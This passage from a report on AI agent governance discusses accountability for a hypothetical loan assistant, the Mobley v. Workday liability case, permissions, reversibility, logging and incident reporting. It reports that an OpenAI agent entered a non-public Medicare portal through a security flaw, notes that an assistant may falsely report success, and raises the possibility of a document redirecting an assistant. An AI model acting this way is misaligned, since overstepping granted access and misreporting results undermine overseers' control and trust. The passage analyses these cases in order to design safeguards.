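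These arguments support naming someone, but the officer is often the wrong choice. A manager who can change the search, reduce the caseload or switch off the sending tool has much more control over how many wrong refusals go out, so that manager should answer for the system. The officer should answer for errors they had a fair chance to catch with the information on the screen and the time available, such as a letter addressed to the wrong person.

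The named manager also needs authority over the assistant, not just a job title. A manager who can't get the vendor's records, pay for an audit or suspend the assistant during a busy month is also in a crumple zone, at a more senior level. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that "liability without accountability is punishment without proof". The lender should therefore write down what the named manager has the power to stop, and check that this includes the assistant.

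### When the vendor may be liable

The leading American case on vendor liability is about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, a vendor of human resources software, and got none of them. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Federal job discrimination law applies to employers, a term it defines to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), the judge held that a vendor can count as an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether the vendor performs the function with people or with software.

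Judge Rita Lin was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to take Mobley's allegations as true. He alleged that one rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Lin thought the middle-of-the-night rejections made it plausible that software had made the decisions. She let the claims that Workday's tools had a discriminatory effect proceed, but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. She also rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers.

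Lin supported her reading with a hypothetical she had put to Workday's lawyer, in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges but the employers using it don't. The employers would lack the knowledge needed for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor couldn't be liable as an agent, it appeared that nobody would be liable.

Lin distinguished software that takes part in the decision from software that only applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way". The loan assistant could fall into either category. A calculator that compares repayments with a 40% ceiling applies the lender's rule. An assistant does much more if it chooses between a three-month and a twelve-month income average, recommends a refusal and sends it. But Lin was interpreting American employment statutes, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the vendor of a loan assistant would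 be liable, especially in Britain or Ireland.

No court has found Workday liable. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for people with age claims to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the age collective and reject the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

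Workday's defence depends heavily on human review. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. On that view, the court would have to examine the vendor's role one job at a time. The argument is strong only if recruiters read the applications that the software ranked low, so records of what they saw would matter a great deal.

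Applicants also need records. To belong to the age collective, they must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. A rejected applicant can't see whether software scored them, so someone with a valid claim could lose it because the record is missing or someone else holds it.

Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. Bot Mutiny stresses that these are Workday's arguments, not findings. Even if the court accepted the comparison, it would be weak evidence, because most job applications fail anyway. Testing whether the software made a difference would require comparing rejection rates for similar applicants.

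An employer can remain liable even when the vendor is liable too. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Under Lin's reasoning, a vendor can't always escape such a claim by blaming the employer.

### Permissions and separate identities

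The lender can give the assistant its own account instead of the officer's login. The log would then record the assistant's actions separately from the officer's, and the lender could suspend the assistant without locking the officer out. The lender could allow the account to read one applicant's file at a time and save a draft, but not to close files or edit other customers' records. If a document did redirect the assistant, these limits would reduce the damage even if no one noticed.

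Narrow permissions do not address the missing exception, and they depend on the systems that enforce them. The OpenAI agent had no permission to enter the non-public part of the Medicare portal but got in through a security flaw. A lender should therefore also isolate the assistant from systems it never needs. Staufer and colleagues found documented isolation of this kind for only nine of the 30 agents.

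Outside organisations may also need to recognise an assistant. Only seven of the 30 agents published stable details that a website could use to verify them, while six looked to websites much like an ordinary person's browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one to sign its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where a request came from.

### Making actions reversible

A lender can make some irreversible actions reversible by changing their order. Instead of a refusal, the assistant could first send the applicant a notice that lists the debts it counted and allows three days to correct the list. The applicant could then mention the car loan before any refusal took effect, without having to complain. The lender could keep the refusal out of the card system until the three days had passed.

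This would be one of the few measures that could catch the missing exception, but every refused applicant would wait longer, and those who didn't understand the notice or didn't reply wouldn't benefit. Holding the letter for three days without telling the applicant would achieve much less, because nobody would learn anything new in the meantime.

The lender also needs a way to stop an assistant halfway through a task. Twenty of the 30 agents had documented controls for pausing or stopping them, but four that run autonomously had none. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. An officer who doubted one letter would be reluctant to stop the whole branch's work.

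### Records and named owners

A full decision record would contain the passages the search found, including those it dropped, the policy and model versions, each tool call with its result, and what the officer saw before approving. Ordinary software should write the tool results directly to the log, so that a bounced email is recorded even if the assistant reports success. This record would let the lender trace the refusal to the search and would protect the officer from blame.

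However, the log would hold bank statements and other private details, so the lender would have to restrict access and eventually delete it. The lender also has to assign someone to review the log, because keeping records isn't enough to catch errors. OpenAI could review its agents' past runs, but it documented the Medicare breach only weeks after it happened.

The manager who owns the assistant is the obvious person to arrange this. Many companies seem to be adopting agents before settling such matters. Bolling cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but only one in five had a mature model for governing them. "Mature" is a matter of judgment in a survey like this, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either one.

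### Reporting incidents

News of the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and at least 29 more before it told Services Australia. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's cybersecurity team began to deal with the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after that email.

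Given those dates, a duty to report immediately could have cut the 92 days by about 38. Cutting the rest would have required finding the breach sooner. The lender and its vendor can at least avoid the inbox problem by naming a contact at each company, agreeing on a deadline for notice and testing the arrangement in advance.

A wrong refusal is harder to report because it doesn't look like an incident. No system failed, no data leaked, and the officer followed the procedure. If the lender counts only breaches and outages, a complaint about a car loan will lead it to correct only that file. The lender should treat any confirmed wrong refusal as an incident, search for other files in which the assistant missed Section 4.2, and reopen them. It should also tell whoever runs the card system, which may still be turning those applicants away.
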